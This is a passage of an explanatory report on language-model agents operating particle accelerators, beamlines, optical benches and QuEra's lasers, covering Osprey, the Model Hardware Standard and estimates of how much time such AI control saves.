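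The PV Finder splits a request into items, here the gaps and the beam size, and identifies the system and keywords for each. A ReAct agent then explores the database one step at a time, using a small set of permitted lookup functions. This carries little risk because a lookup changes nothing on the machine. Once the agent had the names and dates, an ordinary request to the archive returned the past gap values.

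### Writing and running the scripts

When the Assistant needs code, it calls the language model three times. Hellert and colleagues found that a single request could produce fragile or needlessly elaborate code.

1. In the first call, the model describes what the script should achieve.
2. In the second, it defines the form of the results, such as a minimum and a maximum gap for each device.
3. In the third, it writes the shortest Python code that fits both.

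Another program then checks the code for problems without running it, and an operator may read it too. The code runs in a container, an isolated software environment that restricts what the code can access. By default, the code can only read data.

The experiment needed three scripts. The first calculated gap limits from the previous three days of archived values, so no device had to go beyond a gap it had recently used. Only the second script moved equipment, so it needed an operator's approval. It took each device through 30 gap settings in one direction and 30 in the other, waiting 5 seconds and measuring for about a second at each setting, or about six minutes per device. The whole scan took about an hour, enough for roughly ten devices, not counting the time the magnets spent moving. The third script plotted the results.

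The plots showed no significant hysteresis, as the physicists had expected. The Assistant also saved the code, the data and a log so others could check or repeat the work. Its developers estimated that it cut preparation time by a factor of about 100.

### How much one experiment can prove

The experiment shows that the whole chain, from a typed request to a measurement on a live storage ring, can work, but it provides almost no information about how often it does. The developers chose one task that they considered representative and reported the outcome themselves. They had no control group, such as operators timed while preparing the same scan by hand, and they do not report how many attempts the Assistant needed. A single success is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 95%. The number of devices adds little evidence about reliability, because the same script moved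 all of them.

The result is only a partial check, because a script that read an unrelated variable would probably also have shown no difference between opening and closing the gap. A stronger test would give the agent a measurement with a known, non-zero answer and repeat it with requests from people who had not built the system.

Staff can also use the Assistant for simpler jobs from any workstation in the ALS control room. For example, if an operator asks it to monitor the beam current and a cavity temperature, it creates a display that shows the archived history and then updates live. The operator does not have to look up the variables and enter them by hand. Hellert and colleagues do not say how often operators use the Assistant.

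### How Osprey spread

The Accelerator Assistant is built on Osprey, an open software framework from Berkeley Lab. Osprey provides the parts any laboratory would need, such as planning, approval and code execution, and each laboratory adds its own tools and data. According to Berkeley Lab's *The Multi-Office Particle Accelerator Team*, it began as one researcher's prototype.

The Multi-Office particle Accelerator Team (MOAT) has since taken Osprey to other laboratories. MOAT is part of the Genesis Mission, a programme that the US government launched in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. Vay, Edelen and colleagues (2026) write in *Overview of the US DOE Multi-Office particle Accelerator Team (MOAT) project* that MOAT aims to transform how the Department of Energy operates, improves and designs its accelerators. Its seven founding laboratories are Argonne, Berkeley, Brookhaven, Fermilab,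 Jefferson Lab, Oak Ridge and SLAC. At a January 2026 workshop that Reichel describes, Jean-Luc Vay said one of the goals was to put Osprey into control rooms at all seven.

Counts of the sites differ. Hellert, Carpenter and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI as a Middle Layer for Accelerator Control*, named six in a conference abstract in May:

- the ALS and the BELLA laser facility at Berkeley;
- the Advanced Photon Source (APS) at Argonne;
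- SLAC in California;
- the Spallation Neutron Source at Oak Ridge;
- CEBAF, the electron accelerator at Jefferson Lab in Virginia.

*Status of Osprey*, presented by Hellert, Martino and colleagues at the same conference, counted seven facilities and described work at Fermilab, which the other list omits. Berkeley Lab and the Department of Energy now count eight. None of these sources names the eighth, but it may be at Brookhaven, the only founding laboratory without a named site.

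Descriptions of Osprey's status also differ. Berkeley Lab writes that it "runs" across eight facilities, while the Department of Energy writes that it is installed there. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *AI-boosted particle accelerator operations & design* describes it on the same page as both "being deployed" and already installed at eight. Installed software may get little use, and developers have described specific tasks at only four of the sites: the ALS, the APS, SLAC's X-ray laser and Fermilab. Berkeley Lab also reports that fusion facilities and astronomical observatories are adopting Osprey, but does not name them.

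Since the ALS experiment, Osprey's developers have replaced their own planner and tool-selection system with a general coding agent, currently Anthropic's Claude Code. Commercial agents change within weeks, and *Status of Osprey* explains that a small laboratory team cannot keep up with them. The developers now maintain the parts around the agent: the operators' screens, the safety checks, the tools and the connections to each control system. A laboratory can replace the agent or the language model without rebuilding the rest.

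This makes the framework easier to keep up to date, but it also makes the published ALS experiment weaker evidence about the systems now in use, because the planner it tested is no longer part of Osprey. A laboratory that changes its agent every few months would need to repeat its tests each time, since a new model may make different mistakes.

### An X-ray laser and a misleading logbook

At SLAC's X-ray laser, the LCLS, the agent set up an automatic tuning run. Operators there already had Xopt, a package of optimisation algorithms, and Badger, the program they use to run it, but setting up one run by hand can take up to 15 minutes, which had discouraged routine use. When an operator typed a request to tune the machine, the agent used records of earlier runs to choose the algorithm, the settings to vary, their ranges and the quantity to improve.

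*Status of Osprey* reports that the run substantially raised the intensity of the X-ray pulses during live operation, but gives no figure. The optimisation algorithm found the better settings, so an operator who made the same choices by hand might have reached the same intensity a quarter of an hour later. However, a person normally makes these choices, so the division of authority is new.

While helping with troubleshooting at Fermilab, the agent compared logbook entries, a database of the machine's parameters, and live readings. Within minutes, it found that an old explanation in the logbook did not fit the machine's actual configuration, and Fermilab's experts later confirmed this. A program that only searched the logbook could have passed the old explanation on to the operators. This is a single success, and *Status of Osprey* does not report how often such comparisons raise a false alarm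 or miss a real mismatch.

### Faulty monitors and 60 Hz motion at the Advanced Photon Source

Du and colleagues give the most detailed account of everyday tasks. At the APS, physicists use Osprey on the storage ring and the injector that fills it, mostly to analyse data.

In one task, the agent surveyed the beam position monitors that the ring's orbit feedback uses to keep the beam on its path. If the computer that reads a monitor doesn't respond in time, the feedback has to run without that monitor. The agent searched two years of archived data, counted how often each unit had failed, and separated brief glitches from real faults. It then listed the worst units for repair in the next maintenance period.

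After a specialist checked the procedure, the team saved it as a skill, a set of written instructions that the agent can reuse. Staff can now repeat the survey with a one-sentence request. The skill may be more valuable than the first survey because the specialist's check applies to the procedure, not just to one set of results. MOAT's laboratories have begun to share such skills through a common catalogue.

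The archived data were not enough to diagnose the next problem, a beam oscillating 60 times a second (60 Hz). Mains electricity in the United States has the same frequency, so the cause was probably electrical. To detect a 60 Hz oscillation, an instrument has to take more than 120 readings a second. The APS instruments can record magnet currents and beam position much faster than that, but they do so only on request because the data are too large to store continuously.

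The agent configured and fired the trigger for this recording, then searched the signals for a 60 Hz component. It found a common pattern across one family of magnets, and one power supply in which the oscillation was much stronger than in similar units. The APS has scheduled that supply for inspection. A strong 60 Hz signal in a magnet's current does not prove that the magnet causes most of the beam's motion, because magnets differ in how much they move the beam. The supply is only a possible cause until someone has inspected or repaired it and measured the beam again.

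The agent also helped assess a new fast feedback system, which the APS had just switched on in two sectors of the ring. The agent compared the beam's motion before and after the change, under similar conditions, and found a clear improvement in those sectors, though Du and colleagues give no numbers. People had designed and installed the system, and the agent provided a quick first evaluation.

### Measuring emittance with an existing routine

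The APS has also let the agent change settings, in order to measure the beam's emittance at the electron source and at other points in the injector. An instrument cannot read this spread of positions and directions directly, so physicists usually change the strength of a quadrupole magnet and measure the beam's size some distance behind it. In the simplest case, for a thin magnet of focusing strength q and a distance d, the size σ follows

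σ² = (1 − dq)² a + 2d(1 − dq) b + d² c

Here a describes the spread of the particles' positions in front of the magnet, c the spread of their directions, and b how far the two are linked. Physicists measure σ at three or more values of q, fit a, b and c to the results, and calculate the emittance:

ε = √(ac − b²)

The APS already had a program for its own version of this measurement. The agent chose the configuration, started the magnet scan, and returned the fitted values and plots, but it did not write the code that moved the magnets. Du and colleagues consider this arrangement more robust wherever a tested routine exists, because the routine issues its commands the same way each time. The agent can still choose the wrong configuration, but it cannot introduce a new programming error into the scan.

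### Reading data and changing settings

The reported uses differ in their effect on equipment and in how anyone checked the result.

| Facility | Task | Effect on equipment | Check on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALS | Insertion-device scan | Moved the magnet gaps | Agreed with expectation |
| LCLS | Setting up a tuning run | Changed accelerator settings | Measured pulse intensity |
| Fermilab | Comparing a logbook with live readings | None | Experts confirmed it |
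| APS | Survey of beam monitors | None | A specialist checked the procedure |
| APS | Search for 60 Hz motion | Triggered a recording | Inspection scheduled |
| APS | Feedback study | None | None reported |
| APS | Emittance measurement | Changed magnet strength | Used an existing routine |

Only three of the seven tasks changed the beam or the magnets. In two of those, the individual commands came from software that people had written and tested beforehand. In the third, the ALS scan, the agent wrote the code that moved the equipment. The evidence that language-model agents can safely write control code for a working accelerator therefore comes largely from one experiment.

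Mistakes in read-only work cannot trip the machine, but they can still waste time. If the agent had misclassified glitches as faults in the monitor survey, technicians might have replaced good units and left bad ones in place. A specialist can catch such an error any time before the repair by checking the counts against the archive, whereas a bad write may take effect immediately.

The APS keeps most of its Osprey installation read-only and limits writes to well-defined measurements such as the emittance scan. Du and colleagues attribute this caution to the machine's structure. Each beamline is a separate instrument with its own controls, but all the beamlines depend on the accelerator, which has a single control system with a few million channels. Osprey also has no way yet to resolve conflicts between agents that try to use the same subsystem. This has not caused practical problems while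 few agents can write, but the laboratory will need a solution before it lets more agents write.

### Obstacles to wider use

Developers have little opportunity to test agents on working accelerators, because the beam time belongs to users and a failed test could interrupt their experiments. In *Osprey*, a talk at SLAC in July 2026, Hellert (2026) proposed separate test accelerators where developers could deliberately challenge an agent before it reached a production machine. Osprey would then carry the tested abilities to other sites. Researchers at such a facility could also measure failure rates, which the reports from control rooms lack, by repeating the same task many times and counting the errors.

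SLAC's *Contribution List* (2026), the programme of the same meeting, includes a talk by Benjamin Ripman on what SLAC operators had learned from early experience with AI and machine-learning tools. According to its summary, the potential efficiency gains are significant, but important challenges stand in the way of widespread adoption.

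## Language-model agents at beamlines, microscopes and optical benches

Less is at stake when an agent moves equipment at a beamline than when it controls the accelerator that supplies the beam. A wrong command at a beamline usually loses one team some of its beam time, while the other beamlines keep running.

Unlike accelerator operators, beamline scientists also have to find the interesting part of a sample. An X-ray nanoprobe focuses the beam to a tiny spot and builds up an image one point at a time. At 10 milliseconds per point, scanning an area 100 micrometres on each side takes under two minutes if the points are 1 micrometre apart (10,000 points), but nearly three hours if they are 0.1 micrometres apart (a million points). Scientists therefore make a quick overview scan, then choose a small region to scan in detail. Several of the agents now at beamlines help with this choice.

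### Speaking to a beamline

*VISION* (2024) describes a voice-controlled assistant that ran at beamline 11-BM of the National Synchrotron Light Source II at Brookhaven, where researchers study materials by how they scatter X-rays. Language models turn spoken requests into beamline operations, and the software runs with little delay on a modest workstation at the beamline. Its developers call it the first voice-controlled beamline system.

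The assistant's developers built it from separate modules, called cogs, so that adding a task or an instrument doesn't require rebuilding the rest. They expect that moving it to another instrument would take little effort, but the voice-controlled experiment took place at a single beamline.

Voice control changes how a person gives a command but leaves the decision with that person. It also adds a source of error. If the software transcribes "fifty" as "fifteen", the wrong number may still be within the motor's allowed range, so a range check would not catch it. To catch the error, the user would have to see the number before the motor moves.

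Du and colleagues mention two other early systems. CALMS searched the facility's documents and sent commands directly to instruments. Vriza and colleagues built a group of agents that operated the Hard X-ray Nanoprobe at the Advanced Photon Source (APS) and a robot for chemical synthesis. Those agents stored people's corrections and could retrieve them later.

### Experiment Automation Agents

The APS developed Experiment Automation Agents (EAA) for beamline work that involves images. EAA is a harness, a program that passes messages to a language model, runs the tools the model calls and returns the results. It can leave every step to the model, or run a fixed program that queries the model only at certain points. The APS has used it at two instruments, the nanoprobe at beamline 26-ID and a microprobe at 2-ID-D.

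Many interfaces to language models accept only text as a tool's result. A program can encode an image as text, but the model then receives a long string of nearly random characters that it cannot interpret as a picture. EAA therefore takes the image out of the tool's reply and gives it to the model separately, as visual input.

The agent at 26-ID has separate tools for running coarse scans, running fine scans, dividing images into regions, converting image files and running Python code. The tool that divides images uses a vision model called Segment Anything Model 3, which runs on an Argonne supercomputer. The agent also has two skills, one for finding a feature in a sample and one for focusing the X-rays.

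Each scan tool carries out a whole scan, so the agent supplies only the location and a few other values. Du and colleagues warn that a language model becomes less predictable when it has to choose among many small commands. A skill may explain when to use a tool, but it should not contain instrument commands that bypass the tool.

### One scan at the nanoprobe

Du and colleagues describe a session in which the user had overview images of a patterned device. An interface between two regions ran roughly diagonally across the images, and the user asked the agent to "start a fine scan around the center" of the interface.

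The agent inspected the images, identified the interface and fitted a straight line to it:

y = −2045 − 0.58x

The agent put the centre of the interface at about x = 1000. The equation gives y = −2625 there, but the agent used −2624, presumably because it was working with less rounded numbers. It then called the fine-scan tool once with the coordinates (1000, −2624), and the tool carried out the scan.

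The centre of a line is a forgiving target. Suppose that the agent marked n points along the interface, each with a typical error s, and used the ordinary least-squares method to draw the line. The expected error of the line at position x would be

e(x) = s √[ 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² ]

where x̄ is the average position of the points. The error is smallest at x̄, which for evenly spaced points is the middle of the line. With ten such points, it is about 0.32s in the middle and 0.59s at either end. A fine scan also covers an area, so a small error would still leave the interface in the picture. Choosing the right feature matters much more. If the agent had fitted its line to a scratch, the scan would have run just as smoothly and produced useless data.

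In this session, the scientist chose what to measure, the agent converted that choice into coordinates, and the beamline's developers had already written the routine that moved the equipment. A person could have clicked on the same spot in the overview image, so the main benefit is less routine work for the operator. Du and colleagues present the session as representative but give no success rate for such requests.

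### Longer tasks at the Advanced Photon Source

The agent can use the same tools for longer procedures, such as focusing a nanoprobe. A nanoprobe focuses X-rays with a zone plate, a disc of fine concentric rings that acts as a lens. To find the best focus, the agent moves the zone plate through a series of positions, takes an image at each, and compares the sharpness. Software aligns successive images so that the agent compares the same part of the sample each time. The scientists specify in advance how to measure sharpness and what result is good enough.

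At another APS instrument, the Bionanoprobe, a program searches for regions of interest in X-ray fluorescence images, which show where different elements are in a sample. It divides the work among six language-model jobs, including interpreting the user's feedback, reviewing results and adjusting the box around a region. Each job receives a record of the user's aim, the current settings and the last ten events instead of the whole conversation. This keeps the input short and lets the program resume after a restart. But if the record leaves out a constraint the user mentioned earlier, later jobs cannot take it into account.

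Many APS beamlines run experiments with Bluesky, an open-source Python package in which scientists write each measurement as a plan with adjustable values. AutoPILOT, an assistant under development for three sectors of the facility, can list the available plans, answer questions about them and draft a command. The user reviews the command before it runs.

Dozens of APS beamlines also describe their devices and plans in the same format, so BAIT MCP needs only one tool server for all of them. This server passes the agent's requests to Bluesky's Queue Server, which blocks changes to devices while a plan is running. The agent can use any plan that the beamline's staff have already written.

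### Ready-made tools or new code

*Agentic AI for Scalable and Robust Optical Systems Control* (2026) directly compares giving an agent ready-made tools with having a language model write the control code. The developers built AgentOptics, an agent system with 64 tools for eight optical devices. A switch that connects 32 optical inputs to 32 outputs, for example, has two tools, one to read the connections and one to set them. The language model chooses a tool and fills in the values, and the program behind the tool sends the command to the device.

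*Agentic AI for Scalable and Robust Optical Systems Control* reports tests of AgentOptics on 410 tasks, including requests that required several steps, rewordings of the same request, and tests of error handling. AgentOptics achieved average success rates of 87.7% to 99.0% with both commercial models and open models that ran locally. Language models that generated code instead reached at most 50%.

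On 410 tasks, these rates correspond to about 50 failures at the lower end and four at the upper. The difference matters because a real experiment may consist of many such tasks. If each task succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of completing k in a row is pᵏ. For 20 tasks, this is 82% at a success rate of 99.0%, but only 7% at 87.7%. An agent that notices and corrects its mistakes would do better than this estimate.

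The comparison favours ready-made tools partly because their developers had already solved much of the problem. The 64 tools cover operations the developers expected, and the same team designed the benchmark. AgentOptics could not do a task that no tool covers, while a model that writes code might be able to. The result is good evidence for using ready-made tools to operate known devices routinely, but weaker evidence about new kinds of measurement.

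Trapped-ion physicists have given an agent more freedom. QLab, at the University of Maryland, reports that an agent wrote and ran its own calibration code on live experiments there and at the Duke Quantum Center. Software checked that the code stayed within set limits before it ran. The code covered laser cooling of the ions and measurements of how they respond to light. In one case, with some guidance from an operator, the agent closed a feedback loop linking several instruments to stabilise a magnetic field.

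### A common driver for different instruments

Before an agent can operate a set of instruments, someone has to connect them. At the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, scientists had to start seven programs from different vendors in a fixed order to use one microscope rig. Arco Bast, a researcher there, thought of keeping the state of all the devices in one shared table in the computer's memory, where any program could read it.

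This idea led to the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), a common way for agents to find and operate devices. Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude, released it as a research preview on 27 August 2026, as Fortune's *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with universal standard for scientists* (2026) reported. *Model Hardware Standard*, a summary of the pilot projects by the technology company noze, reports that adding a camera to the Janelia rig used to take several days and now takes minutes.

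Anthropic describes the central component as a driver, a program that translates between a computer and a device. Every MHS driver offers the same basic commands, such as "read", which might get a temperature, and "write", which might set it. Drivers also announce their devices on the network in a standard format, so an agent can find an instrument without special software for each pair of machines.

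An instrument's commands leave out much of what a person knows about it. The owner can therefore add descriptions in ordinary language, or answer questions from an agent that writes them. The driver uses these descriptions to produce a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what a user can adjust and what safety limits the driver will enforce. The file might also contain physical facts that do not appear in the device's code, such as the weight of a robot arm.

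Such descriptions could help an agent distinguish commands that seem similar. In one attempt, Berkeley Lab's TEM Agent, a separate system for electron microscopes, changed the scanning direction when it should have changed the sample's orientation. Changing the scanning direction rotates the image on the screen, but the electrons still pass through the sample in the same direction. A reference file explaining each command's physical effect might prevent some of these mistakes, though the agent would still have to apply it correctly.

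Labelling a command "read" or "write" does not show how much it affects an experiment. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* points out that a measurement may use up material or expose a sample to radiation, even when the software calls it a read. The driver's limits, like interlocks, do not stop a command that is wrong but not dangerous, such as one that points a laser at the wrong part of a sample.

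An agent can send MHS commands through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), from a command line, or from a program that it writes. Writing a program lets the agent prepare work that is too long or too fast for a language model to supervise step by step. In one test, Claude adjusted a laser, used a camera to see how the beam moved, and repeated this until it could predict the effect of an adjustment. It then wrote a script that aligned the laser with one command and no further use of the model.

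MHS works with any language model, but currently only with devices that already have a programming interface. Laboratories already had standards for connecting instruments, such as SiLA 2 from 2018. According to noze, MHS is new in that it describes each device, including the device's safety limits, in a form written for a language model to read. Anthropic has not yet published the specification, so outside engineers cannot check how the drivers enforce those limits. The company plans to make the standard open source after the preview.

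### Recovering a laser at QuEra

The MHS pilot with the most measurements comes from QuEra, a company that builds quantum computers from atoms held by laser light. The lasers must keep their frequency stable to about one part in a trillion. A feedback system normally holds, or "locks", each laser at the right frequency, but a strong disturbance can break the lock and stop the quantum computer.

A titanium-sapphire laser contains optical filters that favour certain frequencies, called modes. QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) compares these modes to dips on a see-saw where a ball can come to rest. After a large disturbance, the laser may settle into a neighbouring mode, at the wrong frequency, and still appear to be locked. To correct this, an expert moves a coarse filter far enough to leave the wrong mode, makes finer adjustments, and then checks the frequency against an independent reference.

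QuEra gave Claude control of a dedicated test laser system worth about $700,000, within limits that people set. According to noze, the work cycled through four roles, each filled by a fresh copy of Claude. One proposed an improvement, one wrote it into the recovery script, one ran the script on the laser, and one read the log and decided what to change. The cycle ran hundreds of times overnight.

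The engineers set the scope, reviewed each step and decided what would count as proof of success. More than once, the laser specialist stopped the agent from pursuing an approach that looked right but was wrong. The finished script is an ordinary program that reads the instruments, identifies the type of disturbance and chooses a recovery procedure. It reports success only if the laser is locked and at the correct wavelength.

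QuEra itself tested the script on the same laser system. Its engineers caused seven kinds of disturbance, such as a blocked beam, vibration and large or small frequency jumps, and ran 100 trials of each. The script received no information about the cause. It restored the correct lock in 695 of 700 trials (99.3%) and never reported a wrong mode as a success. Recovery took between 0.9 and 14 seconds, compared with 5 to 10 minutes for an expert.

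If the 700 trials were independent, the true failure rate would probably be between 0.2% and 1.7%. But QuEra attributes all five failures to one condition of the test equipment, so the trials may not be independent. The average also weights every kind of disturbance equally, though some will be much more common than others in a working machine. During the pilot, the laser jumped to another mode by itself 43 times, and the system recovered it every time. These natural events are a more realistic test, but 43 successes are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 7%.

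### The older script and its 58%

The result is widely compared with that of an earlier recovery script, which four QuEra specialists had written by hand. noze gives that script a success rate of 58%, at about 150 seconds per attempt, and attributes the figure to QuEra's account for Anthropic's announcement. Anthropic's summary of the pilot gives only the 99.3% figure, and neither *Holding the Light* nor QuEra's press release (2026) gives a success rate for the older script.

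The 58% is less well documented than the 99.3%. noze does not give the number of trials behind it or make clear whether the older script faced the same 700 disturbances. Accounts also differ on how long the specialists took to write that script. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* cites "several months" from Anthropic's announcement and two to three weeks from QuEra's.

The older script repeated the steps a person would take at the bench, in a fixed order. Claude's version uses a decision tree, so after a small disturbance it adjusts only one or two controls. Engineers could have written a decision tree too, but testing it by hand against hundreds of faults would have taken far longer. The new script does not change once it is finished, so it may fail on a disturbance unlike any that came up during its development.

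QuEra had already automated recovery from common disturbances. Its public machine, Aquila, is available more than 99% of the time, so better recovery could raise that figure by less than one percentage point. The company expects a larger benefit in future machines that run one program for hours or days, because a laser fault partway through could ruin the whole result. QuEra has tested the new script only on the test system and plans to move it to working quantum computers.

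### Tuning the same laser

In a second experiment, the agent tried to make the lock steadier by adjusting 12 feedback settings that affect one another. It evaluated about 12,500 combinations. The software restored the previous settings whenever a combination broke the lock, and no combination caused the laser to change modes. With the final settings, the lock held throughout a 19-hour test. At the earlier rate of 1.6 losses an hour, QuEra would have expected about 30 losses in that time.

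QuEra reports a fivefold reduction in frequency noise, while noze reports a tenfold reduction in the error signal that the agent was trying to minimise, from 15.7 to 1.55 millivolts. Both figures may be correct, because they appear to describe different quantities.

According to noze, a specialist then retuned the laser without seeing the agent's settings, and the team made a stronger check by measuring the noise under both sets of settings with a separate instrument. The noise was nearly the same across most of the range, but the specialist's settings left a sharp peak near 220 kHz that the agent's settings reduced about a thousandfold. The agent had calculated the full noise spectrum after every change, whereas the specialist's usual instruments did not show that peak.

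The agent later found settings for a second wavelength in one unattended night. Unlike the recovery script, this tuning process uses the language model while it runs. Claude could not diagnose faults in the physical equipment, and it sometimes stopped overnight to wait for permission for an action it had classed as slightly risky.

### Who writes the routine and who chooses the target

The cases differ most in who wrote the commands that act on the equipment. The table also shows who set the goal and what the language model does during operation.

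| Case | Low-level routine | Goal | Language model during operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanoprobe scan | Beamline developers | User named the feature | Located it and called the scan |
| AutoPILOT | Beamline staff | User | Drafts a command for review |
| AgentOptics | Developers of the 64 tools | User | Chooses tools and values |
| QuEra laser recovery | Agent, with engineers reviewing | Engineers | None |
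| QuEra laser tuning | Existing feedback loop | Engineers | Chooses settings |
| Trapped-ion calibration | Agent | Calibration, with operator guidance | Writes and runs code |

QuEra's recovery script shows that an agent can write reliable low-level control code. Generated code did poorly in the AgentOptics benchmark, but the conditions were very different. QuEra's agent could run its code on the laser, read the result and revise the script hundreds of times, and the 99.3% applies only to the final version. A laboratory can justify this effort for a fault that recurs for years, but rarely for a measurement needed only once.

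In all six cases, people set the goals, and the agents chose details such as the coordinates of a scan or the next laser setting to try. The agent in the Carnegie Mellon pilot of MHS had slightly more freedom. It could reject a poor measurement and change the range of concentrations for the next one, but the researchers had chosen the experiment and given it that option. Among the laboratories covered so far, only the one Arai described, which works with quantum spins in diamond, let agents propose the research questions.

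## How much time AI control saves

The agents and algorithms at these laboratories each take over one part of a longer job and leave the rest as slow as before. If that part takes a share f of the total time, and the software makes it s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to predict how much extra processors will speed up a program. Here, 1 − f is the share of the time that the software does not affect. However large s becomes, S cannot exceed 1/(1 − f).

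### A hundredfold saving on one step

For the insertion-device scan at the Advanced Light Source (ALS), Hellert and colleagues report that the agent made preparation about 100 times faster, while the measurement still took about an hour. They put preparation by hand at "several hours" without giving a number. If it was four hours, preparation took up four-fifths of a five-hour job, so f = 0.8:

S = 1 / (0.2 + 0.8/100) = 4.8

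The result depends heavily on that assumption.

| Preparation by hand | f | Whole job before | Whole job after | Overall speed-up | Limit if preparation were instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.50 | 2 hours | 61 minutes | 2.0 | 2 |
| 4 hours | 0.80 | 5 hours | 62 minutes | 4.8 | 5 |
| 8 hours | 0.89 | 9 hours | 65 minutes | 8.3 | 9 |

The factor of 100 is also approximate, since a cut from four hours to five minutes would be 48-fold, but this imprecision matters much less. With four hours of preparation, a 48-fold speedup makes the whole job 4.6 times faster, and even a tenfold speedup makes it 3.6 times faster.

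Checking the agent's work also takes time. If an operator spent 15 minutes reading the plan and script before approving them, the overall speed-up would fall from 4.8 to 3.9.

Most of the remaining hour was spent waiting for the magnets to settle after each move. An agent that got the same answer from half as many gap settings would save about half an hour of machine time, more than it could save by writing the script instantly.

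### Staff time and beam time

People can write scripts before their beam time begins, so the hours saved are often staff time rather than beam time. Unfamiliar faults are an exception, because the time spent finding their cause is part of the downtime.

The share of scheduled time in which a machine delivers beam is its availability:

A = U / (U + R)

Here U is the average running time between interruptions and R is the average time to recover from one. Suppose a light source loses its beam after every 50 hours of running and takes two hours to recover. Its availability is 96.2%. If an agent halved the recovery time, availability would rise to 98.0%. Over 5,000 scheduled hours a year, each beamline would gain about 94 hours, and 40 beamlines would gain nearly 3,800 hours in total. Even instant recovery would increase beam time by only 4%.

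An agent could not remove all of the recovery time. If a power supply has burned out, technicians still have to replace it and operators have to restore the beam, even if the agent finds the fault in one minute instead of 60.

A more intense beam can also save time. In the best case from the ALS alignment project, automatic alignment doubled the beam's intensity. If a measurement needs a fixed number of X-rays, doubling the intensity halves the exposure time. But if exposures fill only half of a team's shift, and changing samples fills the rest, the team works 1.33 times as fast overall.

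### Samples, schedules and shots

Much of the work in a light-source experiment happens before anyone reaches the beamline. In *Neutron and photon science facilities at a crossroads*, an editorial from the ALS, Argyriou (2026) writes, "The science is in the sample." Visiting teams may have to grow a protein crystal, make a new magnetic material or charge a battery thousands of times. At two hours per charge cycle, 1,000 cycles take 83 days, which beamline software cannot shorten.

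Teams also have to apply for beam time, often months ahead, and facilities turn some of them down. When one team finishes early, another can use the spare hours only if the facility can change its schedule at short notice and the second team has its samples ready.

In fusion research, the DIII-D tokamak can fire about one shot every ten minutes, or about 48 in an eight-hour day, and faster controllers would not raise that number. Better control could still make more of those shots useful. SPARC is still under construction, which better controllers cannot speed up.

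The table shows how these limits combine in a hypothetical study that takes 363 days. The last column gives the overall speed-up if only the stage in that row becomes ten times faster.

| Stage | Days | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing samples | 60 | 1.17 |
| Waiting for beam time | 90 | 1.29 |
| Measuring | 3 | 1.01 |
| Analysing the data | 60 | 1.17 |
| Interpreting, writing and peer review | 150 | 1.59 |

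The calculation assumes that people would do the same work with or without AI, so it may underestimate the benefit. The physicists at the ALS might never have spent several hours preparing a measurement that they expected to show nothing, but with an agent they could do it with a few minutes' effort. Several such checks might prevent a mistake in a later experiment, and a comparison of hours for one fixed task would not count that benefit.

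### A month of image labelling

The largest time saving that the laboratories report comes from SYNAPS-I, a project to analyse images from seven US research facilities. Its software segments images, which means it marks the structure that each part belongs to. For example, it finds the water-filled and air-filled vessels in X-ray images of a plant. Berkeley Lab's *How a machine learning pipeline could accelerate innovation* (2026) reports that general segmentation models work poorly on scientific images, so the project trains its own.

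Accounts differ on how much time is saved. Argyriou writes in the text of the editorial that SYNAPS-I does in under 15 minutes what used to take days. According to the caption to the plant images, work that took about a month of manual labelling now takes about 8 minutes. Stanford University's *How SLAC is powering America’s AI science transformation* quotes a SLAC scientist who expects the time to fall "from months to minutes".

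The shorter times are credible for the plant scans. Chong, Abramov and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Scan-to-Discovery in 20 Minutes*, timed each stage on 15 scans of grapevine leaf stalks, with four runs per scan. At a supercomputing centre in Berkeley, the average times were:

- 0.3 minutes to transfer the data;
- 0.3 minutes to reconstruct the three-dimensional image;
- 7.2 minutes for the slower of two segmentation models, which run side by side;
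- 1.5 minutes to combine their results.

These add up to a little over nine minutes. Much of the speed comes from the computer. In a separate test on one scan, the slower model took 59 minutes on a single node (four graphics processors) and 6 minutes on 32 nodes. Using more than 32 nodes was no faster. The final step took about 85 seconds on any number of nodes because its work cannot be divided among them. The model times in this test exclude any wait for the supercomputer to become free, which could be longer than the analysis itself.

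The scans were between 1.6 and 15 gigabytes. These timings are not evidence for Argyriou's claim that the 15-minute analysis handles petabytes, because a petabyte is a million gigabytes.

The software also doesn't match its reference labels perfectly. Chong and colleagues divided the area where the predicted and reference regions overlapped by the total area the two covered. This ratio averaged 0.82 over six types of tissue, compared with 0.07 for a general-purpose model. Every version they tried of one model had trouble distinguishing water-filled vessels from a similar-looking kind of fibre. The team also had to train the software on labelled examples, and a new kind of sample may need new ones. A fair comparison would include the time people spend labelling examples and correcting the results.

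SYNAPS-I speeds up analysis. The program that Chong and colleagues timed receives a finished scan and returns a labelled image. It does not control the instrument, because it neither changes beamline settings nor starts the next scan. Scientists can use the image to choose that scan while they still have beam time, which may be worth more to them than the saved labour.

In the hypothetical study above, saving 30 days of labelling would make the whole project 1.09 times as fast, which is a bigger gain than cutting the three days of measurement to zero.

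### What the Genesis Mission expects

SYNAPS-I is part of the Genesis Mission, as is MOAT, the project that is spreading Osprey to other accelerators. According to the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission*, the mission aims to "double the productivity and impact" of American research within a decade by connecting supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and data. Doubling in a decade requires growth of about 7.2% a year.

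Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, leads the programme. In February 2026 he made a much larger prediction, that AI would make research a hundred times faster (Broadband Breakfast, *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery*, 2026). The speedup in the ALS experiment was also a hundredfold, but it applied only to preparation.

Amdahl's law gives the minimum share of research time that AI would have to affect to meet either target through speed alone. To double the pace of research, that share would have to be at least 50% if the affected work became instantaneous, or 62.5% if it became five times faster. A hundredfold acceleration would require at least 99%, leaving at most 1% for every sample, repair and discussion that AI did not speed up.

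Productivity could also double if scientists chose better questions or ran fewer failed experiments. The department's description of the goal does not define productivity or give a starting value, so it will be hard to tell whether the programme has succeeded. At a November conference, Gil and two laboratory directors declined to tie success to any single breakthrough, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*.

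#### Agreements with AI companies

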